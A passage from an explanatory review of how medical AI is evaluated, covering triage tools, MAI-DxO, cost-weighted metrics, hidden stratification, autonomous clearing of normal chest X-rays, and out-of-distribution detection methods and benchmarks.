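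Newer consumer tools can also fail when they have a complete description of the case. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers ran 60 clinician-written cases under 16 different test conditions each, for 960 responses. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. A model can therefore give the same answer when the wording changes, as the models in the stress test mostly did for urgency, and still consistently underestimate how urgent a case is.

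### MAI-DxO and simulated cases

Most medical AI receives all the symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft's MAI-DxO instead has to gather information before it makes a diagnosis. It selects questions about the patient's history and identifies which physical exam findings matter, then orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. An orchestrator program coordinates these steps by simulating a panel of medical experts.

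*Science* published the results in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the benchmark had one set of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and another of more typical emergency department cases.

| Correct diagnosis | Complex NEJM cases | Emergency department cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
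| Physicians | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without | 47% |

A version designed to order cheaper tests still scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems.

Simulation is a good way to measure these large differences. Every doctor and every system can work on the same case, which couldn't happen with a real patient. Researchers can include hundreds of rare diseases that one hospital might take decades to see, and nobody gets hurt if a system makes a mistake. The benchmark also tests how well a system chooses what to ask, which exam questions and complete case descriptions don't.

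MAI-DxO scored about the same on the complex cases and the more typical ones, but physicians did better on the more typical cases, so its lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33. It might shrink further on the routine complaints that make up most of general practice. Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual general physicians, but a hospital would often send its most puzzling patients to specialists. The journal also publishes its cases with their answers, so leakage could inflate the score on the complex set.

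Simulated cases also leave out much of what makes patients difficult to diagnose. A simulated patient answers a question about a symptom clearly, while a real patient might misunderstand it or forget something important. If a system orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the simulator has to invent a result or withhold one. Published diagnostic puzzles include few people with nothing seriously wrong, so they can't show how often a system would alarm such people or order needless tests for them. A correct diagnosis in a simulation also doesn't show that anyone received better treatment or recovered faster.

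Microsoft plans to test some of this with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. The company has not given a start date.

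## Why average accuracy can hide missed abnormalities

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 10,000 chest X-rays, 50 of which show a rare and dangerous finding. Model A misses all 50 and raises 199 false alarms on the other 9,950, so its accuracy is 97.5%. Model B finds 45 of the 50 but raises 398 false alarms, so its accuracy is 96.0%. If the hospital chose by accuracy, it would buy Model A, even though Model A missed every dangerous case. A program that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.5%, higher than either model.

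### Giving each mistake a cost

Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The simplest remedy is to give each its own cost:

expected cost per X-ray = (misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm) / number of X-rays.

A false alarm might cost a minute of a radiologist's time, or it might lead to a CT scan and a week of worry. The cost of a miss depends on what happens to the patient while the disease goes untreated. Doctors often find it easier to choose the lowest risk of disease at which they would want to act. If they would act at a 1% risk, they accept up to 99 false alarms to find one case, so they are treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Net benefit uses this threshold, *t*, directly:

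net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of X-rays. At a 1% threshold, model B's net benefit is 45/10,000 − (398/10,000 × 1/99), or about 0.0041. It is as useful as a model that finds 41 dangerous cases in 10,000 X-rays with no false alarms. Model A's net benefit is slightly below zero, so the hospital would be better off without it.

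The table gives totals for all 10,000 X-rays, with the cost of one false alarm set to 1.

| | A miss is 99 times as bad (*t* = 1%) | 9 times as bad (*t* = 10%) | 4 times as bad (*t* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of model A | 5,149 | 649 | 399 |
| Cost of model B | 893 | 443 | 418 |
| Cost of flagging nothing | 4,950 | 450 | 200 |
| Net benefit of model A | −2.0 | −22.1 | −49.8 |
| Net benefit of model B | 41.0 | 0.8 | −54.5 |

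Model B finds 45 more cases than model A but raises 199 more false alarms, so A is better than B only if a miss is less than about 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Even then, flagging nothing would be better than using A, because all of A's alarms are false.

A cautious model can be the right choice if it finds some of the cases. If model A found 30 of the 50 cases, it would be better than both model B and flagging nothing whenever a miss was between 6.6 and 13.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio in that range might be realistic in a department where a radiologist reads every X-ray within the hour, because a miss by the model would then cause only a short delay.

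Net benefit also depends on how common the disease is. If the dangerous finding were ten times rarer and model B's error rates stayed the same, the model's net benefit at the 1% threshold would fall from 41 cases per 10,000 X-rays to about half a case.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, also shows model A's weakness, with a score of 49% against model B's 93%. But with 50 sick people and 9,950 healthy ones, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 199 false alarms do. That ratio comes from the prevalence in the test set, not from a doctor's judgment about how harmful each error is.

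*Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* tested language models that accept images on X-rays from intensive care. The models' balanced accuracy for findings related to pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was 0.50, the same as guessing. Experienced intensive care doctors averaged 0.77 on good-quality X-rays and 0.99 on poor ones, though there were few positive cases.

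### Hidden stratification

Sensitivity is also an average, taken over everyone with the disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that one label usually covers several visibly different conditions. For example, "lung cancer" includes solid and partly solid tumours, near the centre of the lung or at its edge. Hidden stratification occurs when a good average conceals a model's poor performance on one of these subgroups. The dangerous forms of a disease are often the rarer ones, so missing them has little effect on the average.

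Pneumothorax in the NIH X-rays is a clear example, because a network can learn to detect the tube used for treatment instead of the pneumothorax itself. A radiologist reviewing a trained network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no tube, then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a tube or not. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a tube and 0.77 for cases without one, but 0.87 overall. About 80% of the cases had a tube, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. These patients least needed a diagnosis, since a treated pneumothorax is usually harmless, whereas an untreated one can kill.

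The same researchers broke down the results of a hip fracture model with a very high AUROC of 0.994. The second row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Fractures counted | Share the model found |
|---|---|
| All 643 fractures | 98.1% |
| Average of the four fracture locations, each given equal weight | 96.3% |
| Worst location (cervical, 81 fractures) | 91.1% |
| Subtle fractures at any location (38) | 90.0% |

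Cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, made up 13% of the total but more than half of the roughly 12 misses. Weighting each location equally shows only part of this gap, because the three locations with better results still raise the average.

Reporting only the worst subgroup has problems too. The result for subtle fractures is based on about four misses, so chance could have changed it a lot. The worst subgroup may also be medically unimportant, in which case a developer who worked only on that subgroup could waste effort. In a set of limb X-rays, a model's AUROC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter because worn joints are rarely urgent.

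Finding the subgroups is harder than measuring the model's accuracy on them. Experts can list them in advance, but they may leave out one that matters. They can also study the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but they may not notice a pattern in a rare subgroup. Software can also sort the X-rays into clusters that the model represents similarly and compare their error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had tubes, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It failed to separate the subgroups in the limb X-rays.

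*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason clustering can miss a group of X-rays on which a model does badly. Training teaches a network to ignore details that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as small differences in how a machine recorded the image. If one of those details is what distinguishes the group, the clusters may not show it.

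Developers can more easily compare subgroups that are already recorded. Liu and Yu (2026) write in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* that China's medical device regulator wants developers to report average performance and how it varies with equipment, disease subtype, age and sex. Homeyer and colleagues want test sets to include the information needed to identify such subgroups. Comparing the recorded subgroups would not have exposed the pneumothorax problem, because the NIH labels don't record chest tubes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly notes that training methods that try to improve a model's performance on its worst subgroup generally assume that someone can already identify the subgroups, at least roughly.

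### Why a normal-or-abnormal decision can transfer to new diseases

A model trained to detect one disease can be right about that disease and still fail to flag a patient who has a different one. For example, a pneumonia detector may correctly give a low score to an X-ray of lungs scarred by another disease.

Abnormality detection asks only whether a case departs from normal. It has a better chance of working on an unfamiliar disease because many diseases produce the same visible signs. Tuberculosis, pneumonia and cancer can all cause white patches in the lungs, for example. If a model has learned that such patches are abnormal, it can flag a new disease that causes them. It can't flag a disease that leaves the X-ray looking normal, and it may miss one whose signs resemble nothing in its training data. (OOD detection takes a different approach, flagging inputs unlike the training data whether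 or not they show disease.)

In *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* (2021), Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues tested this at Google. They trained a model on 250,066 X-rays from hospitals in five Indian cities, after removing all known cases of tuberculosis. The X-rays were taken before 2019, so none showed COVID-19. An X-ray counted as abnormal if it had a finding that might need follow-up, so old fractures counted as normal.

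| Test X-rays | AUROC for the named disease | AUROC for any abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| General patients, India | – | 0.87 |
| NIH | – | 0.94 |
| Tuberculosis, two collections | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| COVID-19, two Chicago hospitals | 0.68 and 0.65 | 0.86 at both |

The model transferred well to tuberculosis, although a few cases may have remained in the training data because their radiology reports didn't mention the disease.

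COVID-19 shows the difference between detecting an abnormality and detecting a particular disease. Everyone in those two test sets had been tested for the virus, usually because they had symptoms. Among the uninfected patients, 25% at one hospital and 32% at the other had some other abnormality on their X-ray. Flagging them was correct for an abnormality detector but counted as an error when the model was scored on detecting COVID-19. Many infected patients also had normal X-rays. At a threshold chosen for high sensitivity, the model classified only 59 of the 605 X-rays from the second hospital as normal, and about 26 of those 59 patients had COVID-19, so a normal result did not justify sending someone home without a virus test.

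### Clearing normal X-rays without a radiologist

If a model can recognise normal X-rays reliably enough, it could report them by itself and leave radiologists more time for the rest. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of this idea in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The table is calculated from their counts for six of those studies. A "cleared" X-ray is one the model classified as normal.

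| Study population | X-rays | Cleared | Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared | Cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% | 0.10% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| General population, Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Health screening, South Korea | 5,887 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
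| Hospital patients, Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 2.4% | 5.0% |

The Indian system looks like a milder version of model A. It missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet its accuracy was 99.9% and only one in a thousand of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. Those two figures could be so good despite the missed cases because only 0.3% of all the X-rays were abnormal. The reviewers reconstructed most of these counts from published percentages, so rounding may have distorted the Indian figures in particular.

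The Moscow result also calls for caution. The counts include no false alarms and put 45% of a screening population in the abnormal group, although the same review gives a usual range of 1–20%. Every X-ray that the system didn't clear was probably counted as truly abnormal. Several of the reviewers also worked on the Moscow study. The reviewers conclude that these systems are ready for clinical use, but rate the certainty of their evidence as low.

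In the largest recent British test, a commercial system ran for a year at five hospital sites without affecting care. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* that it cleared 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays. Experts reviewed the cases in which the system and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses. The published miss rate of 0.05% is based on all 63,083 X-rays. But radiologists would still have read the X-rays that the system flagged, so the risk falls on patients whose X-rays it cleared. Among those X-rays, the miss rate was about 0.25%, or one in 400. The review also couldn't find abnormalities that both the system and the radiologist had missed.

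Whether one in 400 is acceptable depends on how often radiologists make such mistakes and how serious the mistakes are. A Danish study of 1,961 patients, led by Louis Plesner, compared radiologists with an AI tool on both measures. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the sensitivity of the radiologists' reports as 87.2%. According to HCPLive, when the AI tool was set to a similar sensitivity, its rate of critical misses was 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists. So the AI's mistakes were more dangerous even when it made about as many. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Plesner attributes this to radiologists taking the patient's clinical situation into account, which the AI doesn't do.

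A stricter threshold can make up for this. Wright's *AI Tool Helps Identify Unremarkable Chest X-Rays* reports that the tool did at least as well as radiologists on critical misses once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. It could still clear 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays at 98% sensitivity, and 24.5% at 99.9%.

The law differs between countries. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the UK, a human must sign off every report. The EU has approved a system from Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced EU clearance for a system that does the same for clearly normal mammograms.

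Nash and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed definition of "normal". Scarring that has been stable for years might be unremarkable in an old patient with lung disease but alarming in a young one. Two systems with the same published sensitivity may therefore have been tested against different definitions of normal.

### When finding an abnormality matters more than naming it

Prioritising abnormality detection makes most sense when every abnormal result leads to the same next step. In triage, a radiologist reads the X-ray sooner if it is flagged as abnormal. Labelling a tumour "pneumonia" therefore does little harm if the radiologist corrects it, but labelling it "normal" could leave the X-ray at the end of the queue. Nabulsi and colleagues estimated that reading X-rays in order of their model's scores would shorten the wait for abnormal ones by 7–28%, but their simulation assumed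 that every X-ray took equally long to read.

Screening is similar, because most people are healthy and further tests can identify the disease. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* describes a Nigerian programme in which software checked for signs of heart disease and chronic lung disease as well as tuberculosis. A tuberculosis detector alone would not have flagged people with the other conditions. But the software marked 3,166 of 9,585 X-rays as abnormal, and a programme like this helps the people it flags only if clinics can examine them.

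How much false alarms matter depends on what staff have to do about them. In the British test, 43% of the X-rays the system flagged were normal according to the radiologist's report. If the system were used only to clear normal X-rays, these false alarms would add no work, because radiologists already read every X-ray. If each flag interrupted someone, the same error rate could make the system unusable. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for medical AI at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down by making them check which detections are real.

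Checking can also be quick. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compared 25,104 X-rays with their finished reports and found 5,289 disagreements. Only 47 were clinically relevant findings missing from the reports, so there were more than 100 false alarms for each one. But a radiologist dismissed most of them at a glance and reviewed the whole list in under five hours, or about six minutes per useful finding. Few hospitals would consider that too much time. The same number of alarms would be much more disruptive at night if each required a doctor to leave another patient.

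Detecting an abnormality is not enough when the treatment depends on the diagnosis. A CT scan of a stroke patient may show a bleed or a blocked artery, and the drugs that dissolve a clot can make a bleed fatal. A model that only labels both kinds of scan abnormal doesn't help the doctor decide whether to give those drugs. Detection is also not enough on a ward where nearly every patient has an abnormal X-ray and the doctor needs to know what has changed since yesterday.

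Newer models can draft a whole report, so hospitals may not have to choose between the two abilities. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a large study in which raters judged that findings were missing in 18.5% of their assessments of AI-drafted chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of their assessments of radiologists' reports. The rates are close, but they don't show which findings were missing, and an overlooked tumour counts the same as an overlooked old rib fracture.

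## Recognising diseases the model was never taught

When a patient's disease belongs to an unknown class, every diagnosis the model can output is wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to flag such cases for a doctor instead. It often works well on images that come from a new scanner or show the wrong part of the body, but much less well on images of a new disease from a familiar scanner.

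### Why an unknown disease gets a known name

Most classifiers calculate a raw score, called a logit, for each disease. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / [exp(*f*₁) + exp(*f*₂) + … + exp(*f*_K)],

where *f*ₖ is the logit for disease *k* and *K* is the number of diseases. The probabilities always add up to 1, so one of the known diseases always comes out on top.

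Suppose a skin model is trained to recognise three diseases, and a photograph gets logits of 9, 5 and 4. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. A second photograph gets logits of 1, −3 and −4, each lower by 8. Its probabilities are the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The second photograph may look little like any of the three diseases, but the model still gives one of them a probability of nearly 98%.

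A model can also be highly confident about an unknown disease because of the features it learned. Training favours features that separate the known diseases from one another, and an unknown disease can share them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. A detector based on the network's features could hardly tell the dogs from the aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with an AUROC of 0.537.

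Some models instead give each disease its own probability. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so when a patient has an unknown disease, the model can give every disease it knows a low probability. But a healthy patient gets the same output, so a doctor could mistake the unknown disease for good health.

### The ISIC 2019 skin challenge

A contest run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) measured how often algorithms mistook skin conditions they had not been trained on for ones they had. Entrants received 25,331 training images from hospitals in Vienna and Barcelona, taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that reduces glare from the skin. The images covered eight classes, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

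The 8,238 test images also included a ninth category of conditions absent from the training data, such as scars, eczema, psoriasis and infections. ISIC (2019) had told entrants about this category in advance. In the task that used images alone, 64 teams submitted 129 algorithms.

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports the results, using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, as the main measure. The best algorithm scored 82.0% on the Vienna images, which came from an older benchmark, and 58.8% on the Barcelona images, which the organisers had collected to better reflect clinical practice.

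The untrained category explains only part of that gap. Across all the algorithms, median balanced accuracy was 68% on the Vienna images, 49% on the Barcelona images without the untrained category, and 42% with it. Most of the drop therefore came from other differences between the two collections.

The researchers also asked 18 dermatologists to classify some of the test images. The table shows the share of each category that the dermatologists and the algorithms classified correctly.

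| Category | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Moles | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Not in the training data | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The top three algorithms beat the average dermatologist on all three known conditions in the table but almost never recognised conditions they had not been trained on. The scoring may have encouraged this. The untrained category counted for only a ninth of the total, so an algorithm that often assigned that label could lose accuracy on the other eight categories.

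To prepare for unfamiliar diseases, the winners trained their algorithm on extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts as examples of "none of the above", but it recognised only 1.6% of the images from categories it had not been trained on. Other teams flagged images when their algorithms spread the probability across many diseases.

Li and colleagues found that adding an "other" class works only if its training examples resemble the inputs the model later receives. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Warts and cysts may similarly have differed too much from scars and eczema to be good training examples of "other".

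The 25 best algorithms correctly labelled 11% of the images showing conditions they had not been trained on, about what random guessing among nine categories would achieve. They labelled 47.1% of these images malignant: 32.4% basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% melanoma and 6.9% squamous cell carcinoma. They labelled scars basal cell carcinoma 44% of the time. Combalia and colleagues think the algorithms probably chose basal cell carcinoma because of colour, since these cancers are pink and so were most of the unfamiliar conditions.

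Doctors who followed these answers would have ordered many needless biopsies. But the conditions missing from the training data were mostly harmless, so the contest provides little evidence about the opposite mistake, labelling a rare cancer as benign. The dermatologists' 26% isn't good either, but they saw only photographs. In a clinic they could have examined the rest of the skin and asked how long the patch had been there.

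### How detectors score unfamiliar cases

An OOD detector gives each case a score, *u*(*x*), for how unfamiliar it looks, and flags the case if the score passes a threshold. Developers usually can't collect examples of every unknown disease, so they often set the threshold using known cases alone, for instance by choosing the value that flags 5% of them.

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability:

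*u*(*x*) = 1 − max *p*ₖ.

Both photographs in the earlier example score 0.024, so a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would flag neither. The method does not distinguish doubt about which known disease is present from doubt about whether any of them is. If a mole looks halfway between harmless and malignant, the model may split its probability evenly and the detector will flag it, even though the training data contain many such moles. But the detector will not flag a patch of psoriasis that the model classifies as basal cell carcinoma with 98% probability.

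Another approach is to train several models and flag the cases on which they disagree. Li and colleagues point out that this disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even though the models have still not been taught the unknown diseases.

Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers *z* from which its last layer calculates the logits. Mahalanobis distance measures how far *z* is from the average features of the nearest known disease:

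*u*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c),

where *μ*_c is the average for disease *c*, and the matrix Σ describes how features vary and move together within a disease. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and adds up the results. A difference of 2 then adds 1 to the score if the variance is 4, but 16 if the variance is 0.25. An unusual value counts for more in a feature that rarely changes.

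The Mahalanobis method treats each disease as one oval cloud of points. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this assumption by measuring the distance to the *k*-th closest training case, *z*₍ₖ₎:

*u*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖.

With *k* = 10, a case counts as familiar if at least ten training cases lie close to it. This method can handle a disease with two very different forms, but it may flag a known disease as unfamiliar if it has only a few training examples.

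The residual method looks for unusual combinations of features. Height and arm span offer a simple comparison, because tall people usually have long arms. A height of 160 cm is ordinary and so is an arm span of 190 cm, but a person with both would be very unusual. In the same way, a network's features vary mostly along a few main directions. If the columns of *W* hold those directions and *μ* is the average of all the training features, the residual is what they can't explain:

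*r* = (*z* − *μ*) − *WW*ᵀ(*z* − *μ*), and *u*(*x*) = ‖*r*‖.

Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, turns the residual into an extra logit, *f*₀ = α‖*r*‖, where the constant α puts it on the same scale as the others. Softmax then has a "none of these" option:

*p*₀ = exp(*f*₀) / [exp(*f*₀) + exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*_K)].

If both skin photographs have an extra logit of 4, the probability of "none of these" is under 1% for the photograph with logits of 9, 5 and 4, and 95% for the one with logits of 1, −3 and −4. ViM can therefore separate two images that get the same score from a detector based on the maximum probability.

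Reconstruction methods don't need a disease classifier. Developers train a network to compress and rebuild images of healthy people, then compare each new image *x* with the rebuilt version *x̂*:

*u*(*x*) = average over all pixels of (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)².

A network trained only on healthy brain scans should rebuild a tumour as healthy tissue, and the difference between the original scan and the rebuilt one will show where the tumour is. *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation* describes a recent version of this idea, with networks trained on healthy brain scans and tested on patients with tumours and strokes. The method detects abnormalities in general, so it flags common diseases as well as unknown ones.

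A score averaged over the whole image can miss small lesions. Suppose a lesion covers 1% of the pixels and the rebuilt image is off by 0.5 there. This adds 0.0025 to the mean squared error, as much as an error of 0.05 in every pixel, which a slightly noisier scan might cause. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, a survey, also warns that healthy people vary a great deal and that scanner artefacts can look like lesions.

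### New scanners are easier to detect than new diseases

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest medical comparison of these detectors. It covers 24 methods and 14 datasets, arranged around three classifiers. One identifies dividing cells in tumour slides, another instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third separates Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI.

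The table shows results on the benchmark's "near" datasets, which resemble the training data but contain something new, such as another type of tumour, different instruments or stroke-damaged brains. AUROC here measures how well a detector ranks unfamiliar cases above familiar ones.

| Detector | Tumour cells | Instruments | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
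| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Residual | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Methods that used features did better than those that used only the classifier's confidence, which often did about as well as guessing. Confidence alone can fail because a classifier can be more confident about unfamiliar objects than familiar ones. When the surgical classifier called a familiar instrument a grasper, a tool for holding tissue, its average confidence was 79%, counting both right and wrong answers. When it gave that name to unfamiliar robotic instruments from operations on pigs, its average confidence was 94%.

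The leading method calculates a Mahalanobis distance at every layer of the network and takes a weighted average of the distances. Its overall result looks excellent, but its performance depends heavily on what has changed in the data. These are its results for the tumour cells.

| Difference from the training images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mainly the scanner | 0.986 and 0.998 |
| Tumour type, plus scanner, stain or both | 0.990 to 0.997 |
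| Tumour type only | 0.715 and 0.738 |

A network's early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours. A new scanner can change these features across the whole image, while a different tumour on the same scanner changes them little. The method was therefore mostly detecting changes in how the images were made. In a hospital, the first patient with an unfamiliar disease will usually be scanned on the same machine as everyone else, so 0.72 or 0.74 is probably a better guide to how well the method would work there than 0.96.

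The leading method also had an advantage because its developers set the layer weights using examples of unfamiliar data. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found that the weights changed a lot with the choice of examples. Their method, PRISM, needs no such examples. It joins the features from several layers into one list, then multiplies a Mahalanobis distance by the squared length of the residual.

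PRISM's average AUROC on the three medical tasks was 0.949, compared with 0.984 for the weighted method. On everyday photographs, PRISM scored 0.900 and the weighted method only 0.544. PRISM is probably the safer choice for a hospital that can't predict what will change. But the medical averages include very easy cases, such as telling brain scans from handwritten digits, so they don't show how well either method detects a new disease.

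*CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, November 2026) measures that more directly on chest X-rays, with normal X-rays and pneumonia as the known classes. Its detector applies a Mahalanobis distance to image features and to measures of how well each image matches written descriptions of the known classes. It separated children's X-rays from the known cases almost perfectly, and everyday photographs perfectly. For X-rays with other findings, its AUROC was only 0.66, the best of the eight methods compared.

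The same detector scored nearly 1.00 at separating healthy brains from brains with tumours, but the two groups of scans came from different collections, so it may have detected differences in how the scans were made. *MARVEL* (2026) ranks unseen classes from the same source as the hardest kind of out-of-distribution test, harder than degraded images or a change of imaging method.

In an earlier contest, *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022), entrants received brain MRI scans from healthy adults and abdominal CT scans, and had to find anomalies in new scans. According to Heidelberg University's summary, every algorithm's performance varied so much between types of anomaly that it was hard to recommend any of them for clinical practice.

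Many of the contest's anomalies were artificial changes to real scans. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* argues that this can bias the results, since an artificial patch may leave traces that no disease would. It also objects that entrants had no diagnostic task, so the contest couldn't show whether flagging a scan would have prevented a mistake.

Better detectors may close some of the gap, but they can only use differences present in the network's features. Li and colleagues tested this limit on everyday photographs by training a classifier on the features of both known and unknown pictures, which a real detector could not do. Even with features from a very large network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a hard test.

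### Most flags can be false even when a detector works

Diseases the model was never taught are usually rare, so even a useful detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases have such a disease, and the detector flags half of these and 5% of the other 990. It raises about 55 flags, of which 5 are correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown disease | 5 | 5 | 10 |
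| Known disease or healthy | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

When 1% of cases have an unknown disease, about 9% of the detector's flags are correct. If unknown diseases were ten times rarer, about 1% would be. The absence of a flag isn't very informative either, since it only lowers the chance of an unknown disease from 1% to about 0.5%.

Benchmarks make false alarms look rarer than they would be in the clinic, because they contain far too many unfamiliar cases. OpenMIBOOD's tumour test has 251 familiar images, while its unfamiliar datasets contain 6,110 on average. With that mix, the same detector would raise about 13 false alarms and 3,055 correct ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be right. Gutbrod and colleagues acknowledge that familiar cases outnumber unfamiliar ones in the clinic.

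AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of cases, but a hospital can't use it to predict how many alarms to expect. Papers therefore also report FPR@95, a false positive rate at a fixed 95% level, but they define it in two opposite ways. Li and colleagues use it for the share of unfamiliar cases a detector misses when it correctly accepts 95% of the familiar ones. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of familiar cases a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

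Gutbrod and colleagues describe their FPR@95 as the rate "when 95 % of the ID data is correctly classified", where ID means familiar, which matches Li's definition. But they also call unfamiliar cases the positive class, which would normally imply Lotfi's definition, and both benchmarks build on the same software. The table shows what OpenMIBOOD's average "near" results would mean for the 1,000 cases under each definition.

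| Detector | FPR@95 | If it means unfamiliar cases missed | If it means familiar cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 12.0% | About 9 of 10 caught, 50 false alarms | 95% caught, 119 false alarms |
| ViM | 48.8% | About 5 of 10 caught, 50 false alarms | 95% caught, 483 false alarms |
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.7% | About 1 of 10 caught, 50 false alarms | 95% caught, 908 false alarms |

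ViM performs almost exactly like the detector in the worked example under Li's definition, but it would flag nearly half of all the patients under Lotfi's. A hospital should therefore ask for both error rates at the threshold it will use, measured on scans of unknown diseases from familiar scanners.

### Unfamiliar inputs or likely errors?

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag any input unlike the training data or any case the model is likely to get wrong. An unknown disease should be flagged under both criteria, because it is absent from the training data and every diagnosis the model can give is wrong. The criteria give different results when the input has changed but the model still works, or when a known disease is hard to recognise.

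Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag changes such as a new scanner, even if the possible diagnoses stay the same. They argue that medical training data are scarce and that it may be hard to build a model that works on every machine, so staff should at least know when the images have changed. The Scottish breast screening results support this, because a detector that flagged the scanner's software update could have warned staff before Mia's recall rate tripled.

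Li and colleagues argue that it is often better to make a model cope with harmless changes than to flag them. Developers design networks to give the same answer when an image is noisier or comes from another hospital, so it makes little sense to expect the network's probabilities to reveal the change. Trying to do both can reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained a network to be uncertain about a broad set of outside pictures, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures fell by more than 10%.

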